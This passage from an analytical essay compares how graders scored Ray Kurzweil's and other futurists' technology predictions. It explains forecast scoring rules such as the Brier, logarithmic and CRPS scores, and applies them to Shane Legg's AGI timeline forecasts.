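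Muehlhauser's other complaints are about how much we can learn from a grade. Graders seldom have a simple baseline to compare it with. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since no one was assigned to check even the best-known forecasting exercises later. Few studies can show which methods made forecasts more accurate, and the old questions may be unlike the ones people face now.

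A grader who fills in the missing parts of a claim can easily favour one side. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version that events could prove false, even if the claim's author might reject it. One of their examples is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Lucas set no limit on what machines could do, so no performance by a machine would refute him. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Events can test that claim, but it is much less than Lucas asserted, so he should get little credit if it proves true.

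### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil built early machines that read print aloud and recognised speech. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technology becomes exponentially cheaper and more powerful regardless of wars or recessions.

In early 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. The science journalist John Rennie, who describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, calculates that these two groups make up 94.4% of the total. In October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil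 (2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book, and rated 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The 86% figure combines the correct and essentially correct predictions, 127 out of 147.

Retellings have dropped the figure's qualifications. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86% of the predictions were correct and 78% were right "exactly to the year". AI for Good, a United Nations website, quotes him as saying that 86% were correct to the year, which would count the 12 late predictions as on time.

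Kurzweil explained each of his grades in 2010. He marked "Individuals primarily use portable computers" correct because laptops had begun to outsell desktops. He also marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct, although laptops have keyboards, because he was now counting music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He pointed out that the original passage was about devices that make phone calls and give directions, which is a reasonable defence of the wider meaning. But a grader who had chosen one meaning of "portable computer" beforehand could not have used laptops as evidence for the first prediction and left them out of the second.

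He was similarly generous with the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded it essentially correct after reaching "close to a dozen" by counting the printer on a person's desk and treating some single devices as more than one computer.

Rennie's best example comes from a talk in 2005, when Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, that was false. Kurzweil could say he meant that small devices would take over much of what computers did, but BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. A prediction earns no credit under a reading that was already true when the forecaster made it.

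Kurzweil has a better argument about lateness. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033, Kurzweil loses the bet, but he says his vision will still have been essentially correct, because his critics expect him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He would have been closer than they were, and a score for dates should reflect that, but counting the prediction as on time would still be misleading.

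### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer got the statements in a random order and graded at least ten. They could answer true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false, and they accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Their instructions were to judge whether a prediction would have helped someone in 1999 plan, not whether it looked impressive afterwards.

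The volunteers made 531 assessments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 58 undecided, 73 weakly false and 172 false. True and weakly true assessments make up 43% of the total, though Armstrong and colleagues report 42% because they added rounded figures. They thought this rate was impressive for such specific predictions. But they took the gap between it and Kurzweil's own figure as a sign that he makes poor use of feedback, and they would trust his trends more than his judgement.

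Another group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that they found 30% of the predictions at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false. He gave their results less weight because he had not randomised the order of the statements for them.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room.

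The 7% comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who used a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% claim in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu retrieved the list as it stood when the article appeared and graded each prediction as written. He marked 4 out of 59 correct. Counting three more that he considered arguable as correct would make it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

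Luu's strictness affects the prediction that matters most for neural networks. According to the Wikipedia list, Kurzweil expected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" to be in wide use by 2019. (A genetic algorithm improves a solution by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the best results.) Luu marked this wrong because the "and" meant both parts had to come true. Neural networks were in wide use by then, and one commenter on Armstrong's results thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. A grader who scored the parts separately would give Kurzweil a hit for neural networks and a miss for genetic algorithms.

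However, the list's summary was weaker than what Kurzweil wrote. In the book he said that most of the world's computing in 2019 would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms, which was almost certainly false. So the prediction is wrong if the grader takes the summary as a whole or goes back to the book, but half right if the grader splits the summary into parts.

Luu also refused to grade the prediction that a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations per second by 2009. He conceded that it was technically true, but objected that peak operations per second is a poor measure of a computer's performance. The objection is fair, but growth in computing power was the core of Kurzweil's argument, so leaving out such predictions excludes some of his successes. Luu left two predictions about tiny machines unchecked because the rest had done so badly that he thought the answers would not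 matter. A grader should not choose which predictions to check based on the score so far.

| Graders | List | Counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009, from the same book | Correct or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009, from the same book | True or weakly true | 43% |
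| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009, from the same book | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019, from the same book | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu | 59 predictions from Wikipedia, for various years | Correct as written | 7% |

### What separates 86% from 7%

The two figures are 80 percentage points apart. The studies overlap enough for a rough estimate of where the points went.

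Armstrong's volunteers had 25 more statements than Kurzweil. Suppose that their list was otherwise the same as his, and that all 25 extra statements were wrong. Kurzweil's score would then fall to

127 / 172 = 73.8%

so dividing the text more finely explains at most about 13 points. The volunteers' figure was 43%, which leaves at least 31 points that come from reading the same text differently. Lateness can explain little of this, because the volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011.

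Partial credit also raises the scores. If only the answer "true" counts, the volunteers' figure drops from 43% to 27.5%. Kurzweil's own total drops from 86% to 78% without the predictions he called essentially correct.

The last 21 points of the drop, from 27.5% to 7%, come from both a different list and a stricter grader. Luu's list included many predictions for 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers found only 12% of those true, so the list probably accounts for a good part of the drop. Luu did not grade the volunteers' statements, so nobody can separate the two causes exactly.

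Dividing a text differently can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Counted as one prediction, the passage is a miss, but counted as two it scores 50%, because Kurzweil gets credit for expecting little change in local roads. But if three predictions all depend on a fourth that fails, counting them separately turns one miss into four.

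Luu argues that even 12% is too high for 2019. Instead of pooling the volunteers' answers, he averaged them for each statement, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But averaging pulls results towards the middle. If four graders answer "true" and one answers "false", the average is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 5 = 1.8

which rounds to "weakly true". By the same method only 32 statements, or 30%, come out as false, although 52% of the individual answers were "false". Luu's 3% is therefore no better a summary than the 12%. He also objects that the volunteers could skip statements, but Armstrong found that leaving out the four who had done so made no real difference.

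### The study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to answer people who dismiss forecasts about advanced AI on the grounds that nobody can see decades ahead. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen as the best-known science fiction writers of their time. Arb used only nonfiction. It gathered 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three had published, and searched them by computer and by hand.

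Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, estimates that the work took about eight person-weeks. Graders gave a prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb also rated difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant something people generally knew already, 3 meant a speculative prediction that followed a trend, and 5 meant a prescient claim with no trend behind it.

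Karnofsky focused on predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein got about 35%. Asimov impressed him most, having written in 1964 that people in 2014 would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky found many of Heinlein's correct predictions obvious, such as the one that there would be no time travel.

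The difficulty ratings were a good idea, because a correct prediction is worth little if everybody expected it. But Arb assigned them decades later, when hindsight bias could make a surprising prediction look easy. Arb lowered one rating from 4 to 3 after Karnofsky had written his first draft, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

Arb published its grades and paid readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to change. Several disputes were over Heinlein. He wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik went up only eight years later. Arb's data collector answered that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, since the passage is about an elderly aunt who lives on the Moon. The reader found the text and agreed that the context suggested this.

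They never agreed about another line, in which Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. The data collector thought this meant cheap travel for consumers. The reader thought it meant that the technology would be ready once somebody paid for it, and noted that Heinlein wrote in 1965 that "we are paying for it", apparently meaning the government's space programme.

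Readers also found some grades that were too generous and others that were too harsh. Arb had credited Heinlein with predicting that a giant radar network and an electronic brain would control all aircraft, but downgraded this to ambiguous after a complaint. Arb had also recorded Asimov as predicting in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years, but his text gave no date before the year 3000, so Arb reclassified the prediction as not yet due.

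Critics can disagree as much about a whole list of forecasts as about a single one. Justin Rye found Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 laughable, but the science fiction writer John C. Wright later called them "both bold and accurate" in *Robert Heinlein’ famous predictions*. Old-fashioned language may be part of the reason. Leech, a researcher at Arb, recalls often smirking at a claim before realising that it had come true under another name.

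Luu thinks Arb and Karnofsky were too generous. Some of the entries Arb marked unambiguously right do not look like predictions. One is a series of questions about whether computers might make professional sport less interesting. Others say that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend will grow somewhat. Luu also objects that Karnofsky left out the whole middle category, which contained near misses as well as ambiguous items. Luu would count near misses as wrong. Suppose a writer has 10 predictions right, 10 wrong and 10 in the middle. Karnofsky's method gives 10 out of 20, or 50%. If all 10 in the middle are near misses, Luu's gives 10 out of 30, or 33%. Arb's scale gave near misses and ambiguous items the same grade, so readers have to go back to the texts to tell which figure is fairer.

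Arb's data collector agreed, in reply to another reader, that most of the entries were nothing like a cleanly worded forecasting question. Karnofsky had called the three writers' record "mediocre" as well as "fine", and had said that other people might judge it differently. The record supports his modest conclusion that thoughtful writers have sometimes made specific, surprising predictions that came true fifty years later. But he also suggested that forecasts about advanced AI might deserve the same trust as predictions with a 50% hit rate on hard questions. The 50% figure depends on too many vague entries to support that comparison.

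### Language models as graders

Most of the cost of a study like Arb's is labour, so Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting organisation, tested whether language models could do some of the work. He asked an OpenAI model to list the technology predictions in an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star* and grade them on Arb's scale. The human readers had found 14 predictions. The model listed 15, but several were versions of the same one, and together they covered 10 of the 14. It gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb.

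The four predictions it missed were two about birth rates and two about space. Spicer suspects that the model did not classify birth rates as a technological subject and had merged the space predictions with similar ones. If so, it understood the text well enough, and its results differed from people's mostly in how it selected and divided the text. The results also varied from run to run. GPT-4o, an older model, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, and o1, a newer one, found between 12 and 17.

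Seven matching grades out of ten is weak evidence, because with so few items the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher grades closer to Arb's. A fair test would need articles he had not used for those adjustments.

Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, hoped to automate most of the remaining steps and grade many more people. Both of his models are well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. A somewhat larger experiment, *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), used new forecasts instead of old texts. A language model wrote 150 forecasts on 15 topics in February 2024, each with a time limit, and an automatic fact-checker graded them that October. Grading is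 easier when a forecast has a clear event and a deadline. Rosenblatt and Good did not write their forecasts to be graded this way, so a model has to interpret them first.

### A procedure for grading

These disputes suggest a procedure.

1. Go back to the original passage and read what surrounds it. Write down the event, date, scope and test before looking up the outcome. Use the same meaning for a word throughout, and reject any reading that was already true when the forecaster wrote.
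2. Separate claims that could come true independently, and group those that stand or fall together. Publish the division, so that others can try a different one.
3. Give the written claims to several graders without the author's name. Luu distrusts Armstrong's results partly because so many volunteers came from LessWrong, a web forum where Kurzweil's ideas are familiar. Graders from different circles would help, as would a shared sheet of facts, since some people may not know what technology was on sale in 2009.
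4. Publish every grader's answer. In the assessment for 2019, all the volunteers agreed that the grandest predictions about virtual reality were false. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".
5. Report the score three times, counting each ambiguous item as 0, one half and 1.

Kurzweil's prediction that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009 shows why graders have to decide what a prediction means before checking whether it came true. Translation apps reached smartphones in the second half of that year, and one became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil defends the prediction by saying that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous. The prediction fails if the phrase means that at least one phone owner in ten used the technology, because the apps had been out for only a few months, but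 it passes if the phrase means that anyone could buy it. The word "commonly" favours the first reading, and a grader who chose that reading before learning about the apps could not be accused of choosing it to suit the outcome.

The last step needs only a little arithmetic. If R items are right, A are ambiguous and N is the total, the three scores are

R / N, (R + A/2) / N and (R + A) / N

For the volunteers' assessments of 2009, let "true" count as right and "false" as wrong, and treat the three answers in between as ambiguous. Then R is 146, A is 82 + 58 + 73 = 213, and N is 531. The scores are

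146 / 531 = 27.5%

(146 + 106.5) / 531 = 47.6%

(146 + 213) / 531 = 67.6%

The other counts in the table were made the same way. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and "partly correct" predictions and the three that Luu thought arguable go in the ambiguous group.

| Graders | Ambiguous = 0 | Ambiguous = ½ | Ambiguous = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 78% | 88% | 98% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 27% | 48% | 68% |
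| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 12% | 30% | 48% |
| Luu, various years | 6% | 9% | 11% |

Leaving out the ambiguous answers, as Karnofsky did, would give a score of 46% for 2009. That is close to the middle score, but this method doesn't penalize a forecaster for being vague. Reporting the full range shows the vagueness as the gap between the lowest and highest scores, which is 40 points for 2009.

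Even at the top of the range, the volunteers' score for 2009 is below the disputed 86%. It reaches 68% if every answer other than a flat "false" counts in Kurzweil's favour. A fair summary of his record is that he was right about roughly half of his predictions for 2009 and less than a third of those for 2019, with a wide margin of error.

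## Scoring dates and probabilities

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% both come from marking predictions right or wrong. That method works badly for predictions about when something will happen, because it ignores how far off the forecaster was. For example, Shane Legg (2009), who co-founded DeepMind the following year, predicted in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and the American machine Frontier officially passed 10¹⁸ in 2022.

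The record when Legg wrote was about 1.8 × 10¹⁵, so he had forecast growth by a factor of about 570. The actual factor was about 250, and a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong. Legg recalled people telling him in 1990, and others in 2000, that such growth couldn't last another decade. The same grader would give the same mark to anyone who said this in 2009, even though they would have been much further from the truth than Legg.

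Probabilities are harder to score than dates. In 2011 Legg put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. No arrival date would make that forecast simply right or wrong. A grader can still use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the probability Legg gave to what actually happened into a score.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the simplest widely used rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is

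B = (q − o)²

where q is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores 1. Anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of 2000. None was built, so if he meant 51%, his penalty is 0.51², or 0.26. If he had been certain, it would have been 1.

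A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The penalty will be (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster's choice of q does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is smallest when q equals p, so the Brier score is proper.

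Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property and reward people for exaggerating. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between q and o instead of its square. Someone who believed that an event had a 60% chance would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so, but only 0.40 for claiming the event was certain.

### The logarithmic score

Good himself proposed another proper rule in 1952, ten years before the talks that led to his paper on ultraintelligence. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

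L = ln q if the event happened, and ln(1 − q) if it did not

The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts score lower. Good scores ln 0.49, or −0.71, under his own rule if he meant 51%, and −2.30 if he meant 90%.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens scores −4.61, and one who gives it 0.1% scores −6.91. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Someone who wrongly declares an event impossible scores minus infinity, and so does their average, however well they do later. Some graders think such a claim deserves this, but it makes the logarithmic score risky for old texts, because forecasters often wrote "never" or "certainly" without meaning a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

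### How the scores treat a near miss

Both rules also work for a forecast that divides its probability among many years. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the year in which the event happened. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for every year, with o equal to 1 for the right year and 0 for the others. Neither rule gives credit for being close, so if an event happens in 2026, probability placed on 2025 counts no more than probability placed on 2060.

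The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does reward closeness. Let F(t) be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by time t, and let T be the time when it did happen. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

where 1[t ≥ T] is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The formula amounts to asking "has it happened yet?" at every moment, working out the Brier penalty for each answer and adding up the penalties over time. The result is in years, and lower is better. For someone who was certain of a single date, it is simply the number of years between that date and the event.

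If a computer first passes the Turing test in 2033, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, treated as certain, would have a CRPS of 4 years, while a critic who had been certain of 2100 would score 67. Kurzweil would get credit for being close but still be penalized for predicting too early a date.

The table compares two invented forecasters. Each gave 10% to 2026, the year the event happened. One put the remaining 90% on 2025 and the other on 2060.

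| Score | 90% on 2025 | 90% on 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, counting each year separately | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Logarithmic | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| CRPS, in years | 0.81 | 27.5 |

Scoring against a single deadline can even reverse the forecasters' ranking. On the question "will it happen by the end of 2025?", the forecaster who was wrong by one year gets a Brier penalty of 0.81, while the one who mostly expected 2060 gets 0.

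Under the CRPS, if a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an event will never happen and it then happens, the penalty keeps growing forever because F never reaches 1. A grader who uses the CRPS on forecasts of human-level AI therefore has to choose a final date and ignore everything after it.

### Events that have not happened yet

Many AI forecasts concern events that may not have happened yet. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that such a patient lived past the end of the study, and they call the observation censored. A forecast of when something will happen is censored in the same way if the grader has to score it before the event.

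Counting only forecasts of events that have happened would bias the results toward people who expected things early, because graders would never count their failures. Marking every unfulfilled forecast wrong has the opposite effect, since it penalizes someone who thought an event would probably take another thirty years.

The solution is to score the probability that the forecaster gave to the event not having happened yet. If c is the date of grading, that probability is 1 − F(c), and the logarithmic score is

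L = ln(1 − F(c))

A forecaster who gave the event a 20% chance of happening by now scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, while one who gave it 90% scores ln 0.1, or −2.30. The Brier penalty for the same question is F(c)², and the CRPS becomes the integral of this penalty over time, ∫ F(t)² dt, taken only up to the present, c.

Scores for an event that hasn't happened yet are provisional. Until it happens, the best score goes to whoever gave it the lowest probability of happening by now, and someone who said "never" has a perfect score. The ranking can change as soon as the event occurs. All forecasts also need to be graded as of the same date, or a grader could make one forecaster look better by picking a convenient year.

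### Turning "likely" into a number

Scoring rules need probabilities, but most older forecasters used words. In March 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

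Organisations have since published official numerical definitions of words like "likely", but the definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. A grader cannot infer from either scale what an AI researcher meant by the word in 1965.

On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do most of these things, but nobody seems to have combined them. In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned pictures, chatted, and stacked blocks with a robot arm.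 It did not process sound, so it didn't quite meet Legg's description, and it was more than two years late.

Legg gave no probability for the proto-AGI, so his Brier penalty depends on what "expect" meant. The penalty is 0.30 if the word meant 55%, 0.64 if it meant 80%, and 0.90 if it meant 95%.

A grader who already knows the outcome may convert a forecaster's words into whatever probability suits it. "Likely" can become 60% when a forecaster they favour was wrong and 85% when that forecaster was right. Using the same conversion for every author prevents this, but it is also unfair, because some people write "certainly" about anything they think more likely than not. Some phrases, such as the "may well" that Luu objected to, may not express a probability at all.

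A grader can limit the error from translating words into probabilities by setting a probability range for each word before looking up any outcomes, then scoring both ends of the range. If one forecaster beats another at every point in the range, the ranking doesn't depend on the translation. If the order changes within the range, the texts are too vague to rank the two forecasters. The Brier score is safer here than the logarithmic score because it hardly changes whether "certainly" is read as 99% or 99.9%.

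### Legg's dates for human-level AI

Legg is unusual among early forecasters because he gave numbers, and gave them more than once. In the 2009 post he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His more precise estimate still had 2025 as the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90% range was 2018 to 2036.

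Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely about the future of AI, objected in the comments that the range was too narrow. He argued that other people with similar knowledge would give very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement. He mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed very strongly with Legg. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, the design of general AI and the growth of computing power all at once, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that his choice of whom to ask might have biased this result.

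Legg's later figures of 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050 come from a 2011 interview for the website LessWrong. TIME cites the interview's 50% estimate and reports Legg saying he first made the prediction more than two decades ago. The interviewer asked him to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and a note spelled this out as no wars and no disasters. If the note were read literally, the war in Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic would void the forecast. The sensible reading is that the forecast applies as long as nothing stops AI research, which has continued.

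Three dates do not say how likely each year is, so a grader has to fill in the rest. The simplest way is to spread the probability evenly between the dates, and to read "by 2018" as "by the end of 2018". Legg then gave 40% to the ten years from 2019 to 2028, or 4% a year. The probability he gave to human-level AI arriving by the end of 2026 was

10% + 8 × 4% = 42%

which leaves 58% for its not having arrived.

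A forecaster who knew nothing about the subject and spread the probability evenly over the 100 years from the end of 2011 would give 1% to each year, 15% to arrival by the end of 2026 and 85% to no arrival by then. The table compares the scores of this forecast and Legg's for each outcome. The CRPS calculation spreads Legg's last 10% evenly between 2051 and 2111.

| | Legg, 2011 | Even over 100 years |
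|---|---|---|
| **If human-level AI arrived in 2026** | | |
| Probability given to that year | 4% | 1% |
| Logarithmic score | −3.22 | −4.61 |
| CRPS, for arrival at the end of the year | 3.7 years | 20.6 years |
| **If it has not arrived by the end of 2026** | | |
| Probability given to that outcome | 58% | 85% |
| Logarithmic score | −0.54 | −0.16 |
| CRPS so far | 0.63 years | 0.11 years |

By every measure, Legg does better than the uninformed forecaster if the machine has arrived and worse if it hasn't. The same holds for an arrival in any year from 2019 onwards, because he gave each of those years 4%. The margins differ, however. If the machine has arrived, Legg gave the outcome four times as much probability as the uninformed forecaster did, whereas if it hasn't, the uninformed forecaster gave the outcome only about one and a half times as much as Legg.

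Legg could also trail the uninformed forecaster for years and still finish ahead. He gave about 1.8% to each year from 2029 to 2050, compared with the uninformed forecaster's 1%. He would overtake that forecaster on the logarithmic score if human-level AI arrived by the end of 2050, and on the CRPS if it arrived by about the end of 2047.

These results could depend on the decision to use the interview and to spread its probabilities evenly. On his blog at the end of 2011, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so very late dates are possible but increasingly unlikely. The spread of that curve, σ, follows from the ratio of the mean to the mode. If the wait began at the end of 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17, so

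σ² = ⅔ ln(17 / 14) = 0.129

This is enough to work out a probability for any year. The next table compares the result with the interview and with the 90% range from 2009, with the 90% spread evenly across the range and 5% on each side of it.

| Forecast | Arrives in 2026 | Not by end of 2026 | Not by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's 90% range, 2009 | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| Legg's interview, 2011 | 4% | 58% | 35% |
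| Legg's log-normal, end of 2011 | 7% | 57% | 11% |
| Even over 100 years | 1% | 85% | 75% |

The choice between the 2009 range and the interview hardly matters for scoring in 2026, but it would matter a great deal by the end of 2036. If human-level AI has still not arrived by then, the range will score ln 0.05, or −3.00, and the interview −1.04. The range would score lower because of the narrowness Shulman complained about, and a grader in 2036 should not quietly use the interview to spare Legg the lower score.

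### When an early date passes

AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry in a public list of AI predictions, gives 2018 as Legg's predicted date for human-level AI and marks the forecast incorrect because that year passed without it, though the entry also notes that he gave a distribution, not a single date. It attributes to him a sentence about the mid-2020s that does not appear in the interview it cites.

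In 2011 Legg gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive by the end of 2018. It did not, so his Brier penalty on that question is 0.01, close to the minimum of 0. The penalty would have been 0.81 if it had arrived.

By the list's standard, anyone who gives an event even a 1% chance of happening next year is wrong if the year ends without it. The only way to avoid that would be to give every year no chance until the event came. Early dates in honest forecasts should pass most of the time. If a well-calibrated forecaster takes a hundred different events and names the date by which each has a 10% chance of happening, about ninety of those dates should pass without the event. If half of the events had happened by their dates, a grader would have reason to doubt the forecaster's calibration, but a single date that passed is almost no evidence about Legg's.

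It does affect his score a little. The uninformed forecaster gave a 93% probability to nothing happening by the end of 2018, compared with Legg's 90%, and so was ahead by ln(0.93 / 0.90), or 0.03. Most of the present gap of 0.38 arose after that, in the years Legg considered more likely.

### What Legg meant by "human level"

Whether Legg is ahead or behind therefore depends on whether human-level AI has arrived, which is disputed. In 2009 he predicted that sceptics would deny its arrival when it came. In September 2026, however, he told the Financial Times that claims of AGI by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

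The 2011 interview does not settle what would count as "human-level machine intelligence", the phrase used in the question. In answer to another question, Legg called "human level" a rather vague term. He said that a machine would no doubt be better than people at some things and worse at others, and that it would make a big difference which things those were.

Legg has since given more exact definitions of AGI. In a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he defined it as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. In a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he called this "minimal AGI" and reserved "full AGI" for a machine that can do everything human minds can, including exceptional feats such as inventing new theories in physics or composing great symphonies.

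Minimal AGI is a harder target than the name suggests. Legg would start with thousands of tasks on which researchers know how well people typically do, and a machine that failed any of them would not qualify. If it passed them all, a team with full access to its inner workings would spend a month or more looking for an ordinary mental task it could not do. He said that the systems of late 2025 spoke far more languages than any person but were still bad at learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job. They could also misjudge which of two cars in a picture was bigger, because they did not allow for distance.

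On that podcast Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave it a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. The first figure looks like a repeat of the 2011 forecast, and CNA reports that he was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026.

But the same figure did not mean the same thing in 2025. Suppose that human level had meant minimal AGI all along. Legg's interview figures gave 38% to arrival by the end of 2025 and 50% to arrival by the end of 2028. Once 2025 was nearly over and the machine had not arrived, the chance that it would do so by 2028 should have been

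(50% − 38%) / (100% − 38%) = 19%

The log-normal from Legg's blog gives 33%, so his later figure of 50% was a considerably bolder forecast. He may have had good reasons for the change, since he had seen 14 years of progress in the meantime. A grader should still treat the two as separate forecasts and score each from the day he made it.

Suppose human level had meant full AGI. Adding three to six years to 2028 gives a halfway date of roughly 2031 to 2034, so Legg's forecast has moved later. It is less clear whether he has become more pessimistic. Had he learned only that the machine had not arrived by the end of 2025, his halfway date would have moved to 2039 under the interview figures, but only to late 2030 under the log-normal from his blog. His 2025 forecast was therefore more optimistic than the interview implied and slightly less optimistic than the blog implied.

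The wording from 2011 fits minimal AGI better, because "human-level" suggests an ordinary person and not Einstein. By Legg's own account, nobody had built such a machine by September 2026. The lower half of the first table therefore applies for now, and Legg scores somewhat worse than the uninformed forecaster. Someone who accepts the claims from Nvidia and OpenAI would use the upper half, where Legg scores much better than the uninformed forecaster, but would be applying a looser definition than Legg's own.

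Legg last revised his forecast on 25 November 2026, five days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls him one of the steadiest forecasters in the field and reports that he moved his timeline forward. According to Inc. Russia, he raised the probability for 2028 from 50% to 65%. The new figure cannot improve his score for 2011. If minimal AGI does not arrive in time, the new forecast will have a Brier penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for the old one.

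### Was Legg the closest?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for arguing that scaling would make neural networks much more capable, was more favourable in 2023, writing that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. He said he had got the timing wrong himself, and recalled how unimpressive neural networks had seemed in 2008, when reading handwritten digits was about the best they could do.

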